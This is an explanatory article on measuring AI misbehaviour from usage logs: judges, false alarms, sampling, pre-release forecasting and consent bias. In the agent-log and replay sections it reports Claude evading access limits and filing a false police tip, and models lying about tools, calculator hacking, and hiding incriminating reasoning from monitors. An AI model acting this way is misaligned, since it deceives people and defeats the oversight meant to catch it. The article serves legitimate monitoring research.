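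Users' mood is an especially poor guide when a model harms people by pleasing them. Someone whom ChatGPT encourages to make a bad investment may end the conversation delighted. OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for closer inspection, and Sheahan stresses that it isn't a goal for the models. This is sensible, because a model trained to keep users cheerful might learn to hide bad news, and the search would then find fewer problems.

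As a check on the method, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using only the text of conversations. They found differences that users and OpenAI had already described, such as GPT-5 having a less friendly tone and making fewer untrue statements. This is good evidence that the judges detect real differences, but weaker evidence that they can find unknown problems, because the check could only include known ones.

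More capable models also made better judges. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 did better than OpenAI o3, which did better than OpenAI o1, both at finding problems without raising false alarms and at rating how serious they were. However, OpenAI had included a higher proportion of bad behaviour in the test set than real traffic contains, so a judge whose flags are mostly correct on the test set can still raise mostly false alarms in production.

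### Going back through agents' logs

Agents may work for hours with nobody watching, so they can fail without any user reacting. Finding these failures requires going back and reading the tool calls. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the results of such a review. During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

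*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of these cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July. Anthropic first searched cybersecurity tests in which Claude wasn't supposed to have internet access, and then other runs in which it could have gone online. At first it looked only for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already reported. After finding no more of those, it searched for less serious cases in which Claude had done something unintended to a real website. The review was still going on when the report came out, and had moved on to lower-risk transcripts and Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude.

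The best-known case took 72 days to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

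As with the contractors' chats, Anthropic could find the tip only because it had kept the transcripts. A live monitor might not have caught it. Anthropic had given Claude a list of prohibited actions, including buying anything and making destructive submissions, but ABC News quotes the company as saying that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. A judge checking Claude's actions against that list could reasonably have approved the transcript. To flag it, the judge would have had to treat lying to a murder inquiry as wrong even if no instruction forbade it.

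Anthropic's log also couldn't show what happened to the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the police website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. Investigators needed Anthropic's log to learn who had sent the tip and the website's records to learn that it had done no harm.

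Anthropic calls the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. That may be right, but outsiders have little to check it against. The report describes four categories but, as Rijo points out, doesn't say how many incidents the company found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred.

Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable source for such reviews. Anthropic warns that models don't always write down what they are thinking. One of its new monitors would also have missed the most serious of the earlier break-ins because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

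Once a review has revealed a problem, a developer can define it and search for it continuously. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its newer tools blocked every case in the October report, though it already knew about those cases when it ran the test. It has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools work reliably.

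### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a company searches 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which involve a particular kind of serious misuse. Its judge has a *sensitivity* of 80 per cent, meaning it flags 80 per cent of the real cases, and a *specificity* of 99.9 per cent, meaning it passes 99.9 per cent of the harmless conversations.

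The judge finds 80 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which is about 1,000.

| | Real misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | about 1,000 | about 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | about 998,900 | about 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 7 per cent of the flags are correct. The judge wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are nearly 10,000 harmless conversations for every real case of misuse. If the misuse were ten times rarer, the judge would find eight cases and still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

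The company therefore can't treat a flag as proof. If each flagged conversation came from a different person and the company banned them all, it would ban about 12 innocent people for every guilty one. Having staff read all 1,080 flagged conversations isn't a solution either. At five minutes each, that would take 90 hours, most of it spent reading the private chats of innocent people such as nurses and crime novelists.

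### What a second look can do

A second stage of review can remove most of the false alarms. It covers only 1,080 conversations instead of a million, so the company can use a more capable model and give it more to read. If this second judge keeps 90 per cent of the real cases, how much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Second stage | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share of flags that are correct |
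|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| A judge that clears 99% of the false alarms | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| A judge that clears 80%, because the same things confuse it | 72 | 200 | 26% |

The last row may be closer to what happens when both judges are similar models reading the same text. If one misclassifies a violent novel, the other may well do the same. A second stage works better when it uses different evidence. At the travel agency, the first judge can flag every conversation that looks like a false confirmation, and the manager can then check the booking record to see whether each flight actually changed.

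In misuse cases, the extra evidence is often the rest of the user's activity. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop in 2025 that the company had identified a Chinese hacking operation this way. Classifiers flagged suspicious activity, and investigators used Claude to help examine many prompts and replies together. Klein explained that a single request to scan a system for weaknesses, for example, could come from an attacker or from someone protecting the system. The wider view matters more as attackers use AI for more of their work. Anthropic (2026) argues in its September threat intelligence report, which covers cases from the previous nine months, that the greater danger lies in what AI adds across a whole attack, not only in its ability to write code that exploits a flaw.

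OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a multi-stage system for monitoring how the company's own staff and agents use its models. The first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. A model then reviews activity, agents investigate further, and people respond to what remains. The methods that take the least compute come first because they have to cover the most traffic.

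With a good second stage, the company can also use a less selective first one. If it loosened the first judge to catch 95 of the 100 real cases, and specificity fell to 99 per cent, there would be about 10,000 false alarms. That would be too many for people to read, but another model could handle them. The second judge that clears 99 per cent of false alarms would leave about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms. The company would find 14 more real cases than before, but it would also have 90 more false alarms, and a model would examine 9,000 more harmless conversations.

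Anthropic took this approach in September 2026, when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and agents for break-ins like the ones it had already found. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed them. The first stage was deliberately broad, so almost all of the flagged transcripts were false alarms. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

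The company's July review, which covered about 141,000 runs and found the first three incidents, had been less thorough. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that was going to investigate the incidents independently. The missed runs included a fourth break-in, from January.

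The second stage could not have found that incident, because the transcript never reached it. In the worked example, the 20 real cases that the first judge misses also never reach the second judge, which loses another eight if it keeps 90 per cent of the rest. The company could look for the 20 by reading unflagged conversations at random, but only about one in 50,000 is a real case. If staff read 1,000, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding one.

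A more practical way to measure misses is to run the whole system on cases where the answer is known. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Such tests can measure how often the monitors miss failures like those in the test set, but they are less informative about unexpected failures, such as an AI model sending a made-up tip to the police.

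## Estimating how often a failure happens

A search can show the travel agency's manager that her assistant sometimes confirms flight changes that never happened. To decide what to do, she needs to know how often this happens and whether a newer model would do it less. She can estimate the current rate from a sample of her logs. The newer model's rate is harder to estimate because no customer has used that model yet. OpenAI forecasts such rates by replaying old conversations through an unreleased model.

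### From a sample to a rate

The manager first has to choose whether to measure failures per reply, per conversation or per customer. Last month her assistant made 40 false confirmations in 20,000 conversations. If conversations average five replies and the failures affected 40 different customers, the rate is 0.04 per cent of replies, 0.2 per cent of conversations or 0.4 per cent of the 10,000 customers. A rate per reply is convenient for comparing models, while a rate per customer is closer to how many people were affected. Anyone who doesn't know which unit she used could misjudge the problem by a factor of ten.

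OpenAI mostly measures failure rates as a share of replies. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, estimates that about 0.056 per cent of the model's replies would break the company's harassment rules. This rate is for the model alone, and users should see fewer such replies because OpenAI has other safeguards that can stop them.

Next, she has to sample at random. OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations where earlier models behaved badly. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment rules on 21 per cent of these prompts but in only 0.063 per cent of its replies to real users, according to Williams and colleagues. These prompts are useful for checking whether a model has improved, but the 21 per cent figure overstates how often users see harassment by a factor of more than 300.

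An analyst should sample the same unit she counts. If she is counting failed replies but picks conversations at random and checks one reply in each, a reply in a two-reply conversation is 25 times as likely to be checked as one in a fifty-reply conversation.

An AI judge can then label the sample, but it has to be the same model with the same instructions each time. If the manager makes the judge stricter in March, the assistant will seem to get worse that month.

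Finally, she needs a confidence interval for her estimate. Suppose she samples 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations and finds four false confirmations. Her best estimate is 0.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. If she drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. She would need roughly four times as many conversations to make the interval half as wide.

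The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. If all four failures involved one frequent flyer with an unusual ticket, the interval is too narrow, and she would do better to sample customers instead of conversations. The interval also accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. A larger sample won't help if the judge is wrong or if customers like Dana have left.

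### Failures too rare to see

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding at least one case in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations (p) and the analyst samples 100,000 of them (n), she should expect three cases on average and has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the same figure for their samples of roughly 100,000 conversations.

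| How often the failure occurs | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Chance of at least one case in 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | almost 100% |
| 3 in 100,000 (0.003%) | about 100,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 10% |

A sample of one million conversations will miss a one-in-ten-million failure about nine times out of ten. That failure would still happen about 100 times a month in a service with a billion monthly conversations.

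By the same arithmetic, an analyst who finds no cases in n conversations can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 3 divided by n. For 100,000 conversations, that limit is 0.003 per cent.

One case is often not enough for anyone to notice a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would reliably find anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure, any of which might be missed by chance. On those assumptions, the rarest failure they could expect to catch had a rate of about 0.003 per cent. This is the same rate as in the 100,000-conversation example, but detecting it required seven times as many conversations.

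The study found no new misaligned behaviour. The main evidence for the assumption about ten cases is that the search would have caught GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. This was an easy test, because calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's errors distort a rate in two ways, because it misses some real failures and flags some harmless conversations. The measured rate combines the two:

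measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the manager's judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, and flags 232 of the 20,000 conversations, or 1.16 per cent. The corrected rate is (0.0116 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.0016 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.2 per cent. The uncorrected rate is nearly six times the corrected rate, mostly because of the false alarms described in the previous section.

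Uncorrected rates can also understate a change. If false confirmations doubled to 80 a month, the judge would flag about 263 conversations instead of 232, a rise of only 13 per cent.

The formula is weak for rare failures because its result depends heavily on the judge's exact specificity. If the specificity were 98.9 per cent, the corrected rate would be 0.08 per cent, but at 99.1 per cent it would be 0.33 per cent. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, she would need people to label about 38,000 harmless conversations, nearly twice what the assistant handles in a month.

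Checking the flags is easier. If the manager compares all 232 with the airline's booking records, she will find that 32 are real. She can then divide 32 by the sensitivity of 0.8 to get the correct number, 40, without knowing the specificity.

Estimating the true rate from a monitor's flags requires its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, which can differ between clear and borderline cases. OpenAI tested the monitor it uses on its own staff's coding agents by running it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged them as serious 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for 63 borderline transcripts. If it flags 10 tasks in every 100,000 and all the flags are right, the true rate per 100,000 is about 10.2 if every case is clear and 14.5 if every case is borderline.

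Sensitivity is probably even lower for unfamiliar failures. OpenAI removed each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn and reran the monitor on examples of that type. The monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, though it gave 95 per cent of them at least the next rating down. At the time, reviewers mainly read cases with the top two ratings.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

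All these methods need logs from the model being studied. A developer deciding whether to release a model has none yet, and by the time it has them, the failures have reached users. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, creates a substitute for these logs in five steps.

1. Analysts pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
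2. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Since earlier replies in the conversation came from the old model, this shows how the new one would continue, not how it would have handled the whole chat.
3. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. Analysts add anything important to their list.
4. The analysts fix the instructions for one AI judge per category. Each judge labels only the new reply, and the share it flags becomes the forecast.
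5. After release, the same judges label real replies from the new model, and the analysts compare the results with the forecast.

In the last step, unlike in most safety testing, the developer commits to a number that can later turn out to be wrong.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The next section discusses the traffic they left out. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 categories. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 was the judge throughout.

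Two simpler methods served as baselines for the forecasts. One used results on the challenging prompts, which were available for nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other assumed the new model would fail exactly as often as the old one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the three releases after GPT-5, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The method got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent), compared with 7 (54 per cent) for the challenging prompts. With smaller changes included, it was right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the challenging prompts.

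The gap is real but smaller than it looks from the percentages. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were in the extremism category, where no model had produced an unsafe reply, so the method predicted no change. Without that category, the score is nine out of ten against seven for the challenging prompts. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can't tell which forecasts deserve more confidence.

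Forecasts of the rates themselves were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7, and half of the errors were larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages.

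For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming the rates would not change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
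| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5 per cent of the actual rate. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been about a third of the actual rate.

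The forecast for calculator hacking had the largest error and was 21 times too low. A developer who compared it with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the behavior to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published forecasts were therefore made blind, but not entirely before the release. The March forecasts did not beat either of the simpler methods by a statistically significant margin.

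After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in its comparisons that both made Deployment Simulation look better than it was. After the corrections, Deployment Simulation still beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The team reported the mistakes in full and no longer treats the result as confirming its hypothesis.

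### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service, or because people use the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues measured these two sources of error separately once GPT-5.4 was in use. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the failure rates in the replays with those in the original conversations. The users' messages were the same in both, so any difference came from the replay. To measure the effect of the change in what people asked, they then compared GPT-5.4's replies to openings from its own conversations with its replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations.

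The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replies with different software from the live service, and it has since fixed this. Tool use is harder to replay accurately. If the agency replayed Dana's conversation with a new model, it couldn't let the model send the airline a real request to move her flight, so it would have to simulate the airline's system, including the timeouts that led to the false confirmation.

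Changes in what people asked mattered less than the team expected, but the four models were fairly similar. A model with an entirely new capability might attract requests that don't appear in older logs.

In a typical category, the failure rate also varied more from week to week during one model's release than from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI changed its system prompts. Replaying only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts. Given this variation, the travel agency's manager has reason not to blame a new model for one bad week.

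OpenAI has kept using the method but hasn't always been able to complete the final check. When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI said its simulation software had changed too much for a fair comparison between its GPT-5.5 forecasts and what happened. This is the same problem as changing the judge in March. The median error from the replay alone was still a factor of 1.5.

The GPT-5.6 simulation showed no calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but the GPT-5.4 simulation had also shown very little. The GPT-5.6 simulation also predicted that the model would falsely claim to have finished work about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's test for such changes was loose enough that about one category in ten would seem to change by chance alone.

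### Replays that models take for tests

A forecast would be too optimistic if the model behaved better because it took the replay for a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4 per cent of real ones, so this was not a big problem for that model. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

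Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that the model was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it. They found such signs in 0.08 per cent of replayed conversations and 0.12 per cent of real ones. Across ordinary tests, the rate ranged from 0.8 to 76 per cent.

More recent results for coding agents are less reassuring. To replay an agent's work safely, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. This model has access to the original session and a copy of the code as it was at the time, so it can often return what the real tool would have. Williams and colleagues tested the replays by asking a judge to pick the real session out of a pair. With this and similar help for the imitating model, the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the replay for the real session rose from 11.6 to 49.5 per cent. That is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

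OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks by the company's staff. The judge chose Astra's replay over the real session 42.6 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it could sometimes tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so 0.76 per cent isn't an exact baseline, but that probably doesn't explain all of the twelvefold difference.

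OpenAI's main finding was that Astra misbehaved seriously about half as often as Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063 per cent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 per cent). The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 0.04 to 0.09 per cent and 0.11 to 0.17 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated.

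A change in the judge's sensitivity could explain more of the apparent improvement. The judge relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious failures but only 40 per cent of Astra's, and raised no false alarms. The true rates would then be 0.17 and 0.16 per cent, and Astra would be hardly any better. However, Astra also did better in tests that examined its actions. The same judge doesn't detect failures equally well in every model, so analysts need to measure its sensitivity for each one.

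### Sampling more where failures are likely

Reviewers of a random sample spend most of their effort on conversations where nothing could go wrong. *Stratified sampling* divides the log into groups, or strata, and takes a larger share from the ones where failures are likely. Williams and colleagues suggest it as a future way to estimate the risk of very rare failures.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. The developer has a log of 10 million conversations, of which 100,000 mention a medicine, and can check 50,000. It might find one or two cases in a simple random sample of that size, so it instead checks 25,000 conversations that mention a medicine and 25,000 that don't.

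Each case must then count for as many conversations as it represents. This *weight* is the size of its group divided by the number checked in that group.

| Group | Conversations | Checked | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a medicine | 100,000 | 25,000 | 4 | 72 | 288 |
| Doesn't mention one | 9,900,000 | 25,000 | 396 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 288 failures in 10 million conversations, or about 3 in 100,000. Without the weights, the developer would divide 72 by 50,000 and get a rate 50 times too high. Anthropic would also need weights to estimate a rate from its internal monitors, which scan 0.2 per cent of some traffic and 0.02 per cent of the rest. Each flag represents 500 calls in the first group and 5,000 in the second.

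The zero in the table comes from a sample of 25,000 conversations, so the failure rate in that group is probably below 0.012 per cent, which would still allow almost 1,200 failures among its 9.9 million conversations. The group may well contain a few failures, because some users describe a pill by its colour or misspell its name. One failure in the sample would have added 396 to the estimate and more than doubled it. The developer therefore has a good estimate for conversations that mention a medicine, but not for the whole log.

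Stratified sampling could make Deployment Simulation more useful for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, but only in the riskiest thousandth of them, its rate in that group is one in 10,000. Replaying the openings of about 30,000 conversations from that group would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, whereas random sampling would need about 30 million. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky, and it may not know this for a failure that first appears in a new model.

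Oversampling also affects privacy, because the conversations most worth checking for dangerous advice are often the ones people most want to keep private. In the medicine example, someone who mentions a medicine has a one in four chance of having their conversation checked, compared with one in 396 for everyone else.

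## Which users and harms the logs miss

In the medicine example, the developer chose how often to check each group of conversations, so it could use weights to correct for uneven sampling. It can't calculate weights the same way for customers like Dana, because nobody sets or knows the chance that they will still appear in next month's log. People appear in a log only if they start using the assistant, and analysts can study them only if their settings or contract allow it. Many people then leave, and few of those who stay ever rate a reply or report a problem. Harmed people may be more or less likely than others to drop out at any of these steps.

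### How far off an average can be

Let Y be 1 for a user whom the assistant has harmed and 0 for any other user, and let p be that user's chance of appearing in the data. In a large population,

observed average − true average = Cov(Y, p) ÷ E[p]

E[p] is the average chance of appearing. Cov(Y, p) is the *covariance* of harm and that chance. It is negative if harmed users are less likely to appear, positive if they are more likely, and zero if harm and the chance of appearing are unrelated. *Health estimate differences between six independent web surveys* (Schnell and Klingwort, 2024) uses an equivalent formula for people who don't answer surveys. The error is small when nearly everyone appears, when everyone has a similar chance of appearing, or when that chance has little to do with harm. Losing many users doesn't cause bias by itself, because if nine in ten left at random, the share of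 harmed users among the rest would stay about the same.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and harms 20,000 of them. Half of the harmed users and 10 per cent of the others leave. Of the harmed users who stay, 5 per cent complain.

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2% |
| Users who leave | 10,000 | 98,000 | 9.3% |
| Users who stay | 10,000 | 882,000 | 1.12% |
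| Users who stay and complain of harm | 500 | 0 | |

An analyst who studies only current users will find a harm rate of 1.12 per cent instead of 2 per cent. In the formula, p is 0.5 for harmed users and 0.9 for the rest, so E[p] is 0.892 and the covariance is −0.00784. Dividing the covariance by E[p] gives −0.0088, so the estimate is about 0.9 percentage points too low. Complaints undercount the harms even more, with 500 reports for 20,000 harms.

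The analyst would also be far too confident. If she treated the 892,000 current users as a random sample, her 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 1.10 to 1.14 per cent. A random sample of about 250 of the original million users would typically give an estimate at least as close to the truth as hers.

*Six Statistical Senses* (2022), a statistics paper, has a similar example from US election polling. It calculates that with slight selection bias (a correlation of only about 0.005 between how people vote and whether they answer), answers from 2.3 million potential voters would estimate Donald Trump's vote share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The same arithmetic applies to chat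 logs, but the correlation has to come from evidence about chatbot users.

### People who never start or barely start

Logs leave out people who never use a chatbot, so a company learns little from them about how its product would work for those people. Studies of later adopters and people in other countries suggest what the usual data miss. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used ChatGPT about as often for coursework as for work. They also used it for religion, translation and earning money online, which a fixed list of categories would merge into generic ones. A safety team using such a list could overlook a failure that mainly affects religious advice.

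These donors aren't typical of their countries either. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same donations, acknowledges that they come from crowd workers willing to share their histories for money.

Researchers often also remove the lightest users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which studies what chat histories reveal about people, excludes users who had sent ten or fewer messages, a tenth of the total. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 people and required each to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only four were 65 or older. These rules make sense for studying long-term use or what a whole history reveals, but neither study would include a 71-year-old who opened an account after an operation, got a bad answer and never came back.

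How researchers recruit people can also change the results. Schnell and Klingwort had six German survey panels ask the same health questions. Even after adjusting for age, gender, education and region, the panels that had recruited online differed from each other more than random samples would be expected to. Two studies of donated chats could disagree for the same reason.

### Whose conversations analysts may use

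OpenAI's 2026 forecasting study filtered out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attachments, OpenAI's employees, and Codex, the company's coding agent. Williams and colleagues describe their failure rates as most representative of "this filtered slice" of traffic.

The rates for ChatGPT as a whole could be higher or lower than those in the study. People who upload a blood test or a contract probably ask about more serious matters than people who type a quick question, and those who choose a temporary chat may have something sensitive to discuss. But business users may be more careful than consumers. The study excluded all these conversations, so it can't show how often they go wrong.

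One of the study's tests suggests that the choice of conversations matters. The team replayed conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts still identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. WildChat's conversations are also older than the ChatGPT traffic, so consent may explain only part of the gap.

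Medical research has better evidence on how consent changes a sample, because hospitals already hold records for both the people who agree and those who don't. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (2023), de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that reused health records. One of them randomly assigned 1,129 Australian mothers to either an opt-in or an opt-out procedure for letting researchers link their children's vaccination and hospital records. In the opt-in group 21 per cent of mothers agreed, while 95.6 per cent of the opt-out group stayed in. The mothers who opted in were older, better educated and richer than those who didn't, but the opt-out group showed no significant differences of this kind.

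A sample can be biased even when most people consent. About 90 per cent of patients with invasive breast cancer agreed to join a New Zealand register. Of those who agreed, 3 per cent had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 13 per cent of the rest, some of whom may never have received a consent form. The rate for all patients would be about 4 per cent, so the register understated advanced disease by about a quarter.

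The bias can also go the other way. Geneva's university hospital wrote to 44,819 former inpatients to ask whether researchers could use their data, and 23 per cent agreed. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, found that 7.6 per cent of those who agreed had cancer, compared with 4.2 per cent of those who didn't reply. Heart disease was also more common among those who agreed, but dementia and drug abuse were less common. The hospital's data-protection policy excluded the 2,761 people who had actively refused, so the study can't show how they differed from the others.

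The medical studies show that people's willingness to share data can depend on what researchers want to measure, but the percentages don't apply to chatbots. A patient with dementia may be unable to respond to a consent letter, while a chatbot user only has to click on a pop-up. Medical records also cover nearly everyone a hospital treats, whereas chat logs start with people who chose the product.

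*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 237 donated their chats. Respondents were more likely to donate if they were single, told chatbots more about themselves or had lower well-being. An analyst who treated the donated chats as typical could therefore overestimate how many users were in distress.

In another study, donors and non-donors were much more alike. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 425 ChatGPT users who donated further data with 342 from the same group who didn't. Both had a median of about one conversation every four days. This is some reassurance that the second request didn't skew the sample, but the comparison covers only people who had already shared ChatGPT data once. It is also better evidence of how much people use ChatGPT than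 of how often it harms them.

These findings make it hard to have both privacy and accurate figures. Whatever the law requires, asking users to opt in gives them more control but can leave a small and unrepresentative sample. An opt-out usually keeps more people in the sample, but partly because many never find the setting.

Bosmani and colleagues want hospitals to explore opt-out consent with tighter ethical oversight, arguing that patients also have a right to care based on sound research. Their argument is persuasive for a study of dangerous medical advice from chatbots, but it would be weak for a study of which features keep people subscribed, where a distorted sample would mostly hurt the company.

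Even an opt-out system can't guarantee accurate figures for rare harms. In the Australian trial, 4.4 per cent of mothers opted out. If the same share of chatbot users opted out and a failure harmed one user in a thousand, every harmed user could be among those who opted out.

### Who leaves and who talks most

An analyst can include the 10,000 harmed users who left in the worked example by sampling from all conversations held during the period, instead of only those from accounts that are active today. This works only if the company kept the old logs. If it deletes chats after 30 days, an analyst who starts in March will find nothing from a user who left in January.

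Among the people who stay, a few may account for most of the log. Suppose 10 per cent of users have 50 chats a week and the rest have two. For every 100 users, the heavy users have 500 chats a week and the others have 180, so a tenth of the users account for 74 per cent of the chats.

A random sample of chats overrepresents heavy users, which skews the measured failure rate if the assistant fails them more or less often than other users. Heavy users may have learned how to phrase a request so that the assistant gets it right. If it fails in 0.1 per cent of their chats and 1 per cent of everyone else's, the failure rate in a random sample of chats will be about 0.34 per cent, compared with 0.91 per cent when averaged over users. Williams and colleagues gave each user message an equal chance of selection, so someone who sent 100 messages counted 100 times as much as someone who sent one.

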